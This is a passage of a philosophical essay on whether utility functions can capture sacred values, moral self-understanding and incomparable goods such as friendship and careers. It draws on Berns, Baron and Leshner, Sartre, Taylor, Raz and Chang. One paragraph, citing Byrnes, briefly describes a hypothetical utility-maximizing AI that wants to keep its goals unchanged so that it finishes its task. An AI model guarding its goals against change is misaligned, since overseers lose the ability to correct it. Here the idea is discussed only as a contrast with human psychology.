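Thirty-two of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about any sale. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to moral judgment, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which other studies link to recalling rules. Statements they later offered for sale produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex that were also more active in choices people said they based on costs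 and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people handle sacred values by looking up a rule instead of calculating utility.

The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants were paid the average over all items, sold and unsold. Selling one more answer could therefore add at most $100/62, or about $1.60, to a participant's payment. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that the value per item was low, but argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, since few people named prices close to $100. But someone who won't sign away her belief in God for $1.60 might do it for $10,000, especially since signing committed her to nothing.

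A later study only partly matched these brain results. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, a 2019 study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, found that sacred values were associated with less activity in the parietal cortex, as Berns and colleagues had found. But it also found less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps the region where Berns and colleagues had found more. The 2019 study used a different task, in which the supporters rated how willing they were to fight and die. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, cautions that studies of this kind chose people for their extreme views.

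A utility function can represent people's choices without existing in their heads, so even perfect brain data would not settle whether one can represent these people. A man who follows the rule "never deny God" makes the same choices as one who calculates that denying God is always the worst option, and the same function represents both.

### Priority, insult or pose

At least three explanations, each leading to different predictions, could account for why someone refuses money for sacred land. She may have a lexicographic preference that gives the land strict priority, so that money matters only between options that are equally good for the land. She may feel insulted by the offer, which lowers the value of the whole deal to her. Or she may have a price and deny it in the hope of raising it.

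| Explanation | Adding money to a deal | A symbolic concession by the other side | A tiny risk to the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Slightly less opposition | Little effect, unless recognition is also sacred | She refuses it, whatever the benefit |
| Insult | More opposition, if the insult outweighs the money | Less opposition, because it shows respect | She may accept it, if nobody is trying to buy her |
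| Bargaining pose | Less opposition in private, perhaps a show of anger in public | Little effect, since it is worth little | She accepts it if the benefit is large enough |

If land has strict priority over money, the money should make the sweetened deal more attractive than the basic one, because both give up the same land and so tie on the sacred good. But the absolutists reacted worse to the sweetened deal. Lexicographic preferences, the standard mathematical picture of a sacred value, therefore cannot by themselves explain the best-known experiment on sacred land.

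The insult explanation fits people's responses to both money and symbolic gestures. Suppose that, for a refugee, the basic deal is worth −10, the payment adds 2, and being treated as someone with a price subtracts 5. The deal with the payment is then worth −13, while an apology that adds 4 would bring the basic deal up to −6. Ginges and colleagues predicted that larger incentives would cause more outrage, but each of their experiments compared one incentive with none, so they could not show whether the insult grows with the sum. If the insult doesn't grow, a large enough payment would outweigh it. The explanation works less well for someone who refuses to trade a forest when there is no buyer to insult her.

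Participants in a political survey could always be posturing, since they may hope that negotiators will read the results. But someone who is posturing has little reason to soften when the other side gives up something of no practical use. Lim and Baron found that protected values did not seem to result from posturing. In the sale of beliefs, participants gained nothing by bluffing, because refusing to sell lost them a small amount of money.

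Leaders may mix the three. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, as saying in 2006 that an Israeli apology for 1948 would make it possible to talk about negotiating over the right of return. If he meant it, the right of return did not have strict priority for him, and the apology mattered to him as more than an opening bid. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, also interviewed leaders in the conflict and suggest ways to reframe such disputes so that negotiation can begin.

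### How firm the refusals are

Tetlock (2003) argues in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once it is presented as a routine or tragic one. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) similarly uses the case of General George Marshall to argue that a taboo against a weapon can stop restraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with other norms.

People can hold a value sacred and still accept a trade once it is reworded as a tragic trade-off, though a sceptic will say that such a value was never sacred. If Robert's million dollars would buy equipment that saves ten other children, then describing his choice as lives against lives is more accurate than describing it as a life against money. Someone who accepts the trade under that description has not put a price on Johnny. The sceptic has a stronger case when people accept a sacred trade described as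 *routine*, since this suggests that they were objecting to the label.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested firmness more directly, by asking people to think of exceptions. In the first experiment, students considered a list of actions that included cutting down an old-growth forest and buying clothes made by child workers, and said that no benefit could ever justify 57 percent of them. When asked to imagine a benefit that would, they could do so about half the time, but they gave up only around 10 percent of their protected values as a result. In a later experiment, people wrote down possible exceptions for some actions and not for others. The share of actions covered by protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent where people had written exceptions, and stayed at about 46 percent where they had not.

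In two-thirds of the cases where two protected values conflicted, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws, people didn't think it immoral to cut either program to save the other. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems fair for some of them, but even in the experiment where asking for exceptions worked best, people went on protecting about two-thirds of the values they had protected before. The subjects were also mostly American students and internet volunteers with little at stake, unlike the settlers and refugees.

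### One chance in ten million

Strict priority has a more serious problem when there is risk. A woman who gives a forest strict priority must choose whatever gives it the best chance of survival, and may consider other benefits only when the chances are exactly equal. If a program would halve child malnutrition but add one chance in ten million of losing the forest, she has to reject it. In practice, almost everything she does changes the forest's chances slightly, since even driving to work might start a fire. Exact ties would hardly ever occur, so other benefits would almost never affect her choices.

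Baron and Leshner found that people with protected values do not live like this. They asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive wild species to extinction. When the benefit was certain, these were the shares of cases in which they approved:

| Chance of harm | Harm acceptable if unlikely enough | Harm never acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
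| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Even people who had a protected value in a given case approved the wheat more often when the harm was less likely. They may have treated a chance of one in ten million as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the amount of harm, and the amount also affected their answers. Still, in most of the protected cases people rejected the wheat even at the lowest risk, so some of them may apply strict priority when they answer a question on a screen, even if they don't when they drive.

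The woman can refuse every price for the forest and still accept small risks to it if her utility follows a version of the promise-keeper's formula. Let b be the size of some other benefit, and suppose her utility is b/(1 + b), plus 1,000 if the forest survives.

1. As with the promise, no benefit can buy the forest, because her utility is always below 1 without it and at least 1,000 with it.
2. If she accepts a risk p of losing the forest in return for b, her expected utility is 1,000(1 − p) + b/(1 + b). If she declines and gets no benefit, it is 1,000.
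3. She therefore accepts whenever p is less than b/(1 + b) divided by 1,000. For a benefit of 1, she accepts any risk below 1 in 2,000. For an enormous benefit, she accepts risks up to almost 1 in 1,000, but never more.

She satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, including continuity, and she can drive to work. But the value she places on other benefits has a ceiling. Once b is large, doubling it adds almost nothing for her, even if b is the number of children saved from malaria. Baron and Leshner note in passing that someone who accepts a trade at a low risk should also accept it at a high one, unless the value of the benefit has a maximum.

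Some philosophers think such a ceiling is worse than the problem it solves. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends preferring a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large value to a guaranteed modest one. Wilkinson argues that people who refuse must turn down attractive trade-offs and either rank similar gambles inconsistently or care absurdly about tiny differences in probability. A defender of strict priority could use this argument to say that letting tiny chances decide our choices is less absurd than it sounds. But Wilkinson's gambler can still weigh a small chance of one great good against a small chance of another, whereas under strict priority nothing else counts.

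A better defence, also open to the promise-keeper, is that running a risk and selling are different acts. This fits Baron and Spranca's idea that protected values are rules about actions, but it needs a way to tell selling from risking. A company that knowingly takes a one-in-ten chance of destroying a forest for profit seems to have sold part of it, and if it takes that chance with fifty forests, it will probably destroy about five.

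### Katsafanas's defence of closed questions

The philosopher Paul Katsafanas argues in *Philosophy of Devotion* (2022) that refusing to trade a sacred value can be rational. He gives sacred values three features, which he calls inviolability, incontestability and dialectical invulnerability in the book's ninth chapter, *Irony, Affirmation, and the Appeal of Inarticulacy*. Inviolability means that a person who holds a sacred value must not sacrifice it for any amount of an ordinary good. Incontestability means that she must not even contemplate trading it for most other things. Dialectical invulnerability means that she may think about arguments against it but does not let her commitment depend on how they turn out.

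The last feature sounds like plain dogmatism. Katsafanas defends it roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people can always find good grounds to question their most basic values, and no argument conclusively establishes how to weigh those values against each other.
2. Someone who let every commitment depend on the latest argument would therefore waver, or lose her sense that anything was worth doing.
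3. Devotion to a person, a cause or an ideal requires a commitment that does not waver in this way, and central parts of ethical life depend on devotion.
4. So it can be rational to hold some values closed to argument and trade-off, even though no argument shows which ones to choose.

Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine benefits that would justify violating a protected value, which Katsafanas says a devoted person must not do. Some values weakened after this exercise, which may explain why people guard them and why Tetlock's participants thought worse of the administrator who hesitated. It doesn't show that those values were never sacred.

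Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, argues that morality as we know it presupposes that some values are incomparable, a belief we can adopt or reject but cannot prove true or false. One of Reiff's examples is a man whose wife dies in an accident caused by a careless driver, a loss that nothing can replace. Katsafanas's sacred values need not leave gaps in a ranking as incomparable values do, because the ban on sacrifice already places the sacred good above every ordinary one.

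The obvious danger is fanaticism, because if no argument shows which values to hold sacred, a person can put a cruel value beyond question as easily as a kind one, and nobody can reason him out of it. Katsafanas looks for ways to be devoted without becoming a fanatic in the ninth chapter. Another objection draws on the philosopher Richard Moran, who argues that an attitude is alien to a person, like a phobia, if it persists after she has judged it unjustified. *Identification, Alienation, and Devotion* (2025) defends the core of Moran's view while granting that Katsafanas is partly right. If Moran is right, a commitment that no reflection could change is unlikely to be the deepest part of who someone is.

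Under Katsafanas's definition, a person must not trade a sacred value for an ordinary one. The definition gives no rule for choosing when two sacred values conflict, as when a settler has to choose between his claim to the land and keeping his children out of a war. Someone who holds both values sacred may have no ranking of the two options.

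## Sartre's student and desires judged worthy or base

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a student in occupied France who faced a conflict of this kind. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he longed to avenge him. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans and had fallen out with his mother. The student was his mother's only comfort. He could leave for England to join the Free French Forces, or stay with his mother and help her to live.

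Staying would certainly help the student's mother, while leaving might achieve nothing, because he could get stuck in a camp in Spain or end up filling in forms in an office. A decision theorist would ask about the odds. Suppose useful service is worth F to the student, supporting his mother is worth M, a wasted journey is worth nothing, and p is the chance that his service would be useful. Leaving has the higher expected utility if p is greater than M/F. He could estimate p by talking to people who knew the route, but he could not work out M/F, even by learning more about Spain.

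Sartre argues that no moral doctrine can settle the student's choice either. Under Christian doctrine, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but that leaves open whether he owes more to his mother or to the soldiers, and which road is harder. Under Kant's ethics, he should treat people as ends and not as means. If he stays, he treats his mother as an end but risks treating the soldiers who fight for him as means, and if he goes, he risks the reverse. Asking for advice doesn't help, because someone who picks a priest in the Resistance over one who collaborates already knows roughly what he will hear. Sartre's answer was "You are free, therefore choose".

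The student had hoped to let his feelings decide. He would stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre objects that the student can find out how strong this love is only by acting on it, just as a man can't prove he would give up a sum of money for a friend until he has done so. If the student stays and then gives his love as the reason, he is arguing in a circle. Sartre's objection seems too strong, since the student's earlier sacrifices for his mother were some evidence of his love. But smaller sacrifices could not show how he would weigh her against going to war.

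Sartre's view of feelings is close to revealed preference theory, in which a preference is a disposition to choose. He writes that "we are unable ever to choose the worse". But an economist takes the student's choice as evidence of a ranking he already had, whereas Sartre thinks the choice creates the ranking. If Sartre is right, a utility function can represent the student's choice only after he has made it, because he had no ranking before then.

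### Why the student has a dilemma at all

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor answered Sartre in *What is human agency?*, an essay he first published in 1976 as *Responsibility for Self*. Taylor grants that the student may have no rule for deciding, but denies that his choice creates the claims on him. If it did, the student could end his dilemma at any moment by declaring one of the claims dead. He could also make buying an ice cream an agonizing dilemma, then drop it when he got bored. He can do neither, because both claims bind him before he chooses which one to act on. If he leaves, he will still feel that he has abandoned his mother, and if he stays, that he has failed his brother.

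Sartre could reply that the student's earlier choices made the claims binding, since Sartre holds that people form their feelings by what they do. A son who had never looked after his mother might not feel torn. Taylor's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the claims don't come from the choice the student faces now. They may come from his past choices, his upbringing, or some truth about what sons owe their mothers.

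Taylor's argument does not supply M/F either. The student may feel both claims strongly and still find his options incomparable. Taylor adds an account of how a claim can bind someone who would rather be free of it.

### Lunch, a swim and a cowardly act

Taylor starts from Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, which is a desire to have or not to have some other desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want not to want it. Frankfurt thought that this ability to evaluate one's own desires distinguishes people from other animals. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) explains that Taylor divides such evaluation into two kinds. In weak evaluation, a person asks only which desire is stronger or how to fit several desires together. Taylor calls someone who evaluates desires only in this way a simple weigher. In strong evaluation, a person judges desires as noble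 or base, and asks what kind of person would act on them.

Taylor illustrates the difference with a man who is hungry but puts off lunch so that he can swim while the pool is open. If the pool changed its hours, he would happily do both. Taylor contrasts him with someone who is strongly tempted to do something cowardly. Nothing in this person's circumstances stops him from acting on the desire, but he refuses because he thinks doing so would be base.

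One might say that he simply has a stronger desire to be brave. Taylor can accept that he has this desire, but it doesn't conflict with his fear the way lunch conflicts with swimming. No change in circumstances would let him be brave and also do the cowardly thing, because being brave partly consists in not giving way to cowardly desires.

Strong evaluation therefore refutes the theory that a person's utility is the sum of the desires he satisfies, each counted by its strength. For the man at the pool, satisfying one more desire is always a gain, but the man who wants to run away would think less of himself if he did. A utility function can still represent both men, as long as it gives running away a lower number than standing firm. Taylor also calls the higher goods "incommensurable" with ordinary desires, but the two could still be ranked without a common unit.

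Strong evaluation can concern everyday matters. Transit's *Charles Taylor*, a birthday tribute by Taylor's co-author Jocelyn Maclure, gives the example of someone who feels a surge of envy or vanity, steps back, and asks how the kind of person he wants to be would handle it. Taylor thinks a person's answers to such questions make up much of his identity. A list of other facts about him, such as his birthplace and abilities, would leave out what those facts mean to him.

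### What makes a shrill voice shameful

In *Self-interpreting animals*, Taylor extends this account from desires to feelings. Explaining why something is shameful, unlike explaining why a falling rock is dangerous, requires knowing what the person thinks of himself. Taylor's example is a man ashamed of his shrill voice. A recording would show how high the voice is, but not what is shameful about it. The man is ashamed because he wants to be strong and self-possessed, and to him or to people around him, a voice like that suggests weakness or hysteria. Another man could have the same voice and feel no shame. Describing what the first man feels therefore requires saying what is shameful for a person with his standards.

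This is compatible with Sznycer's finding that people feel more shame where others would disapprove more, since people usually learn their standards from those same others. But it means shame isn't simply a discomfort that varies in strength, like a headache.

It also means that a change in how the man describes himself can change what he feels. If he comes to believe that his idea of a manly voice was only a prejudice, his shame may fade or turn into anger at the people who taught him that prejudice. In an earlier essay, *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor writes that becoming clear about oneself "changes the object known". Understanding his shame better may change the shame itself, whereas a table stays the same when someone measures it more accurately.

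Not every new description will work, since the man can't cure himself just by repeating that his voice is charming. Taylor thinks people can be wrong about themselves, often through a kind of self-deception. He disagrees here with Sartre, who describes a Jesuit he met in prison. The Jesuit had lost his father as a child, gone to school on charity, failed in love and, at 22, failed a military examination. He concluded that God did not intend him for worldly success, and joined the order. Sartre says the Jesuit could just as well have decided to become a carpenter or a revolutionary, and that the interpretation was his alone. On Taylor's view, the Jesuit was also trying to get something right about himself, and might have failed.

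From these claims one can build a challenge to utility functions:

1. A strong evaluator ranks his options partly by which of his desires he considers worthy.
2. Which desires he considers worthy depends on how he understands himself.
3. He can revise this understanding, and doing so changes his feelings and desires as well as his opinion of them.
4. A question about what he prefers can prompt such a revision. So there may be no fixed ranking for a researcher to record.

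The last step is the weakest. Baron and Leshner found that people gave up some protected values after writing down exceptions, so questioning people can change their answers. But people kept most of those values, and a person can go for years without revising how he sees himself. His ranking may be stable during that time.

Meijer's examples suggest that changing one's values differs from changing one's tastes. The difference matters because an economist could point out that tastes change too, and nobody thinks this makes utility functions useless. Someone who wanted vanilla ice cream yesterday and wants strawberry today doesn't have to account for the change. But if she stopped caring whether people drown, she couldn't dismiss this as a change of taste. She would have to think either that she had been wrong to care or that something had gone badly wrong with her. Either way she would be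 judging her old ranking, and a list of her choices before and after would not contain that judgment.

### Two people who refuse cake

Another of Taylor's examples is someone who eats too many cream cakes and decides to stop. He may think it degrading to let his appetites rule him. Or he may reason that cake raises his cholesterol, makes him fat and so deprives him of other pleasures. Both reasons lead him to refuse cake, but only the first is strong evaluation.

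Imagine two people who each refuse cake for one of these reasons. A function that gives 1 to refusing and 0 to eating represents them both. But they would respond differently to new circumstances:

| What changes | Refuses for the sake of health | Refuses because gorging is degrading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses |
| A pill makes cake harmless | Eats | Refuses |
| The person decides that disgust at appetite is only a puritan prejudice | Refuses | Eats |

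A defender of utility functions can easily handle the pill. Harm to health is part of the outcome, and anyone can check whether the cake causes it, so "harmless cake" can have its own number. The change of mind is harder to handle because the function must now depend on the person's self-understanding, s, as well as on the option. We write this function as u(option, s).

Such a function exists if the person has a complete and transitive ranking under each self-understanding. But she has made all her choices so far under her old self-understanding, so they show how the function must rank options for the old s but not for the new one. A researcher could assume either that she will eat the cake after changing her mind or that she will still refuse it, and both assumptions would fit her past choices. To predict which she will do, he would have to know why she refuses, and the original function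 leaves out her reasons.

Now suppose the two people eat cake every day. One enjoys it without misgivings, and the other despises himself for it. If we look only at whether they eat, a single function represents them both, assigning 1 to eating and 0 to refusing. This function does not distinguish a choice someone endorses from one he regrets. Sartre's remark that we never choose the worse has the same defect, since the second man regularly does what he considers worse.

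Choices between menus can reveal part of the difference. The man who despises himself for eating cake may pay to keep it out of the house, like the tempted person who prefers a menu without the selfish option. The man who eats it contentedly will not. But a third person, who worries only about his cholesterol, may also pay, as a precaution. A fourth may regret every slice but not pay, because he is too ashamed to admit that he needs the cake kept away from him. So willingness to pay shows that someone wants help to choose differently, but not whether he considers his desire base or merely bad for him. Nor can we conclude that someone who won't pay is content.

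This matters to anyone who wants to help. The harmlessness pill would solve the third person's problem completely, but it might make things worse for the man who despises himself by removing his best excuse to stop.

### Doubts about the strong evaluator

The philosopher Owen Flanagan doubts that one can divide people into strong and weak evaluators. As Meijer recounts, Flanagan points out that everyone scratches an itch, and that people with high moral standards plan their holidays much as others do. If Taylor widens the idea of a strong evaluator to include anyone who judges desires as better or worse, then it also includes a snob who is convinced that his clothes and social class are superior.

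Meijer thinks that Flanagan has misread Taylor, and that the simple weigher is meant to show what human life would be like without strong evaluation, not to describe real people. Meijer also cites Ruth Abbey's point that Taylor never claimed every choice involves strong evaluation, and Nicholas Smith's point that strong evaluation can concern more than morality. Taylor himself says it may be aesthetic. On this reading, the snob does qualify as a strong evaluator, although Taylor would say that the snob's judgments, like anyone's, can be mistaken.

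These replies save the concept of strong evaluation but make it harder to use. If only some choices involve strong evaluation, and even a preference for certain clothes may do so, a researcher needs a way to tell which preferences a change of self-understanding could overturn, but Taylor doesn't offer one.

Taylor's account can also seem too intellectual, because he credits the strong evaluator with an ability to articulate what matters that the simple weigher lacks. Many people would never betray a friend but could not say why, beyond "I couldn't do that". A defender can answer that their standards show in what makes them ashamed, whether or not they can state those standards. Taylor later called his use of the word "evaluation" a mistake, but for a different reason. The word suggests that we create our values by evaluating things, a view he had criticized in Sartre.

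In his later work, Taylor adds the claim that the goods we recognize depend on "constitutive goods" or "moral sources", such as God or nature, which make them good and inspire us to pursue them. Laitinen (2004), in *A Critique of Charles Taylor's Notions of “Moral Sources” and “Constitutive Goods”*, objects that one can be a realist about morality without this addition, and that it distorts the basic insight. This seems right, at least for the question of utility functions, because the people who refuse cake differ in their reasons whether or not those reasons depend on constitutive goods.

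### A single system for every motive

A more radical objection is that worthy and base desires are not different kinds of thing. In *Morality is not about willpower*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Phil Goetz argues that people make all their decisions with one system, where moral preferences work like tastes in food or art. None of these preferences reliably outweighs the others, so Goetz thinks people roughly add them all up. He also reports that when he talked himself into acting less ethically, it took more willpower than being good, which is hard to explain if morality is always a struggle against what one wants.

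Goetz can account for some of what Taylor describes. He notes that altruistic preferences often have the word "I" in them. A man who likes to help old ladies across the street would not get the same satisfaction from paying someone in another city to do it, even if more old ladies got across. A utility function can include who did the helping, because anyone can see that.

But Goetz's main argument for a single function proves less than he wants. He says that by adding parameters, one can fit a utility function to any behaviour, however the brain produces it. If so, a good fit is no evidence that the brain has a single system. And like unlimited redescription, a function with enough parameters predicts nothing.

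Goetz also claims that someone who struggles between a selfish act and a right one must want both about equally. If that were true of Sartre's student, a slightly safer route through Spain should have ended his struggle, which is hard to believe. The first commenter on the post describes agonizing over whether to pirate an expensive album. About half the time he pirates it and feels bad, and the other half he pays without enjoying it. He asks what he is doing when he pays, if not using willpower. Goetz could say that the two desires are equally strong, which fits how often he acts on each. But that doesn't explain why he feels bad after pirating the album, when paying only leaves him with less money.

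In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) offers an explanation of this asymmetry. He treats the brain as a learning system with inborn rewards, such as one for eating when hungry. He proposes that another, which he calls Approval Reward, makes people feel good when someone they are paying attention to seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. It also works when they only imagine what others would think, so people can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

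On this account, most desires that people endorse come from Approval Reward, and the ones they call urges mostly come from the other rewards. So someone can want candy and wish she didn't, or dislike homework and wish she liked it. The desires she endorses are roughly those that would impress her friends and idols if they could read her mind. In Byrnes's terms, the man with the pirated album feels bad because he imagines what people he admires would think of him.

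The proposal is speculative because it depends on groups of brain cells that Byrnes hypothesizes. If it is correct, it challenges Taylor's view that strong evaluations respond to something real and are not just strong feelings. Meijer quotes Taylor as accepting that one can't dismiss explanations of why people have these experiences as irrelevant to whether the experiences are valid. An inborn taste for approval would be such an explanation. It would explain why people think cowardice is worse than courage even if there were no truth about the matter, though it would not show that they are wrong.

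Byrnes's account does not tell Sartre's student whom he *should* admire. The student could imagine the approval of the Free French or of people who admire a devoted son, and which approval moves him more depends on whom he already admires. Asking whom he should admire looks like strong evaluation again. Byrnes could answer that earlier rewards shaped whom the student admires. That might let us predict what the student will do, but it would not help him decide, for the same reason that choosing a priest did not.

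Byrnes and Goetz both trace moral motives to ordinary machinery in the brain, but they disagree about utility functions. Byrnes thinks that, on common assumptions, building Approval Reward into an agent that maximizes a utility function could not produce the effects it has in people. An agent that wants only to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting that, because otherwise it might stop before finding a cure. People have no such general reason to preserve the desires they endorse, and they are usually glad to change if their friends and idols would admire them for it.

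A defender can fairly reply that a function may represent a person's choices even if she is not that kind of agent. At any given time, her urges and endorsed desires may together produce a consistent ranking. But that ranking would last only as long as she admired the same people for the same things. Byrnes, starting from brain chemistry, therefore finds much the same instability that Taylor found in self-understanding.

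## Refusing money for a friendship

A person may have no ranking of some options even if her view of herself never changes. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that anyone who ranks friendship against money is incapable of being a friend. If he is right, and if people's preferences follow their judgments, almost everyone's preferences violate completeness.

### The billionaire's offer

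Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, explains Raz's argument with the example of an eccentric billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who will end a close friendship, in this case with a woman called Eve. Most people would refuse, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz's argument starts from these reactions and runs roughly as follows:

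1. Refusing such offers indignantly is part of being a friend. Social conventions determine what friendship involves, and someone without these reactions has some other kind of relationship.
2. The reactions express a high regard for friendship, so they must rest on a belief about how friendship compares with money.
3. That belief can't be that friendship is worse than money or exactly as good, since neither would express high regard. It can't be that friendship is better, because people would then be happy to *buy* friends, and they are as unwilling to buy them as to sell them.
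4. The only belief left is that friendship and money are incomparable, so a friend must believe this.

Raz doesn't think everyone must believe that friendship and money are incomparable. In his view, someone who puts money first isn't mistaken, but is "simply incapable of having friends". So the two are incomparable for people who have friends, but may be comparable for others.

Raz acknowledges that people move away from their friends for better-paid jobs. He thinks this differs from taking money to stop seeing a friend, because work and friendship are both parts of a life and people may balance them as they choose. Similarly, many people would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to a carcinogen but accept higher wages for a job that exposes them to one. A utility function that counts only friends and dollars cannot distinguish moving for a job from selling a friendship. The outcome must also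 include whether the person sold something, which an observer can at least check.

### Chang's replies

Chang thinks the last step asks too much of friends. Someone who believes that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar can still be Eve's friend, and we might expect any real friend to agree with her. Or suppose a philosopher asks her whether friendship and money are comparable, and she has never thought about it before. Her answer can't show that all her past friendships weren't real.

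Believing that friendship and money are incomparable also seems the wrong way to express high regard for friendship, because incomparability holds equally in both directions and so favours neither. Someone who finds a career in law incomparable with one in music isn't showing special respect for law. Chang suspects that people who call friendship "incomparable" mean that it is far better, as when a critic calls a pianist's performance incomparable.

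People's unwillingness to buy friends is also weak evidence that friendship and money can't be compared, because friendship has to grow out of care for the other person, which money can't buy. Chang thinks a lonely yacht owner should accept if God offered him a shared past with a friend in exchange for his yacht.

Someone who would refuse both to buy a friend and to sell one can still have a consistent ranking. Raz considers a person who wants above all to avoid exchanging friendship for cash, and who otherwise prefers friendship to money. We can fit both refusals by assigning 3 to keeping a friend, 2 to keeping one's money, 1 to buying a friend and 0 to selling one. Raz accepts that such a ranking is consistent with people's choices, but denies that it captures how they value friendship. He may be right, but a utility function only has to match the choices.

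Chang also points out that people can weigh particular friendships against money. She describes a slightly forced friendship with the local butcher, which consists of small talk about children and the weather. She thinks it has some value, but less than a million dollars' worth of ordinary goods. Her friendship with Eve, however, may be better than a million dollars and remain better no matter how much money one adds. Chang calls such a friendship "emphatically better" than the money.

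A version of the promise-keeper's formula represents both judgments. Suppose someone values m million dollars at m/(1 + m), the butcher's friendship at 0.1, and Eve's at 1. She would give up the butcher's friendship for anything over about $111,000, but would not give up Eve's for any sum. So on Chang's account, the indignant friend may have an ordinary utility function.

### Love, respect and weight

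The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also concludes that friendship and money are incomparable, but for a different reason. She thinks that calling something good means that it makes sense to value it, and that people value things in different ways. They love their mothers, respect strangers and feel awe at paintings, and these attitudes differ in kind, not only in strength. In her terms, money has a "weight" and a friend has a "status". Anderson imagines someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In ordinary moral thinking, this person would consider what she owes to her mother and to her friend, without adding up their values.

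Anderson then argues that a comparison must serve some practical purpose to be true or justified, so two goods are incomparable if there is no good reason to compare their overall value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view makes such comparisons neither true nor false, which is a weaker claim than Raz's.

Chang replies that a purpose for comparing two goods can nearly always arise. The judge of a youth art contest, for example, might have to rank a piece of doggerel against some subway graffiti, silly as that may seem. Chang also thinks Anderson wrongly assumes that comparing two goods requires a common unit or a duty to produce as much value as possible. Chang seems right. Anderson gives a plausible description of how people think about their mothers and friends, but a daughter who gives each person their due still chooses one action over another. If her choices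 are consistent, a utility function can represent them.

Some evidence suggests that people don't find it hard to rank friendship and money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas studied choices among goods that people normally buy and sell, stand-ins for those goods (such as money), and things that people can't trade or that lose value if traded (such as friendship). Participants tended to choose things like friendship over the other two kinds, and found the choice easiest when the alternative was money. Beattie and Barlas think participants followed a rule instead of calculating a trade-off. Such a rule still produces a ranking. People are more likely to lack one when they find it hard to choose, as they often do between careers.

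### A slightly higher salary

Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer on $80,000 a year (career A) or a musician on $40,000 (career B). She has thought about it for months and prefers neither. Now the law firm raises its offer to $85,000 (career A+).

1. If she were indifferent between A and B, a utility function would have to give them the same number, so u(A) = u(B).
2. She prefers A+ to A, since it is the same job with more money, so u(A+) > u(A).
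3. It follows that u(A+) > u(B), so she should now prefer law to music.
4. But she doesn't. The extra $5,000 leaves her as undecided as before.
5. So she was not indifferent between A and B. Since she did not prefer either one, her preferences are incomplete.

This is the small-improvement argument, which Raz applied to the value of careers. The version about preferences is older. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a form of it in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

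Philosophers disagree about why such careers are hard to rank. Raz thinks they are incomparable. Donald Regan thinks one career is always better, or the two are exactly equal, and that we often can't tell which because there are so many considerations. Regan may be right about the careers, but the graduate's preferences could still be incomplete. If she considered how likely each career was to be better, and by how much, and found them exactly balanced, then adding $5,000 to one should make her prefer that career. Her ignorance explains why she is still undecided only if she can't put definite odds on how the careers would turn out, or doesn't know how much she cares about what they offer.

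John Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is. He imagines holding the musical career fixed and lining up legal careers from worst to best. Music is better than the worst of these and worse than the best. For some in between, it may be neither true nor false that law is better, and learning more about law firms wouldn't settle the question. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument relies on a principle that implies, roughly, that if it is false that music is better but not false that law is better, then law is better. Other philosophers have offered many counterexamples to this principle, so vagueness may explain some hard choices and incomparability others.

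In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) defends her fourth relation, being "on a par", by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one with hardly any talent. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. If such a small difference in creativity can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

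Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether this is a version of an ancient puzzle called the sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who keeps applying that rule will end up calling a single grain a heap. Chang's small steps may add up in the same way.

Parity may be less of a problem for utility functions than it seems. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par if a person can rationally prefer either one. The graduate could then prefer music, her sister could prefer law, and each could have a complete ranking and her own utility function.

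### Two utility functions instead of one

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann proposed dropping completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed his approach in 2004. In this theory, a *set* of utility functions represents a person's preferences. She likes x at least as much as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. If some functions give x the higher number and others give y the higher number, she has no ranking between them. If the set contains only one function, her preferences are complete.

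Suppose the graduate scores law 4 out of 10 for fulfilment and music 8, and that she can't decide whether fulfilment or money matters more to her. Two functions represent her, where f is fulfilment and s is salary in tens of thousands of dollars:

u₁ = 2f + s and u₂ = f + 2s

| Career | Fulfilment | Salary | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
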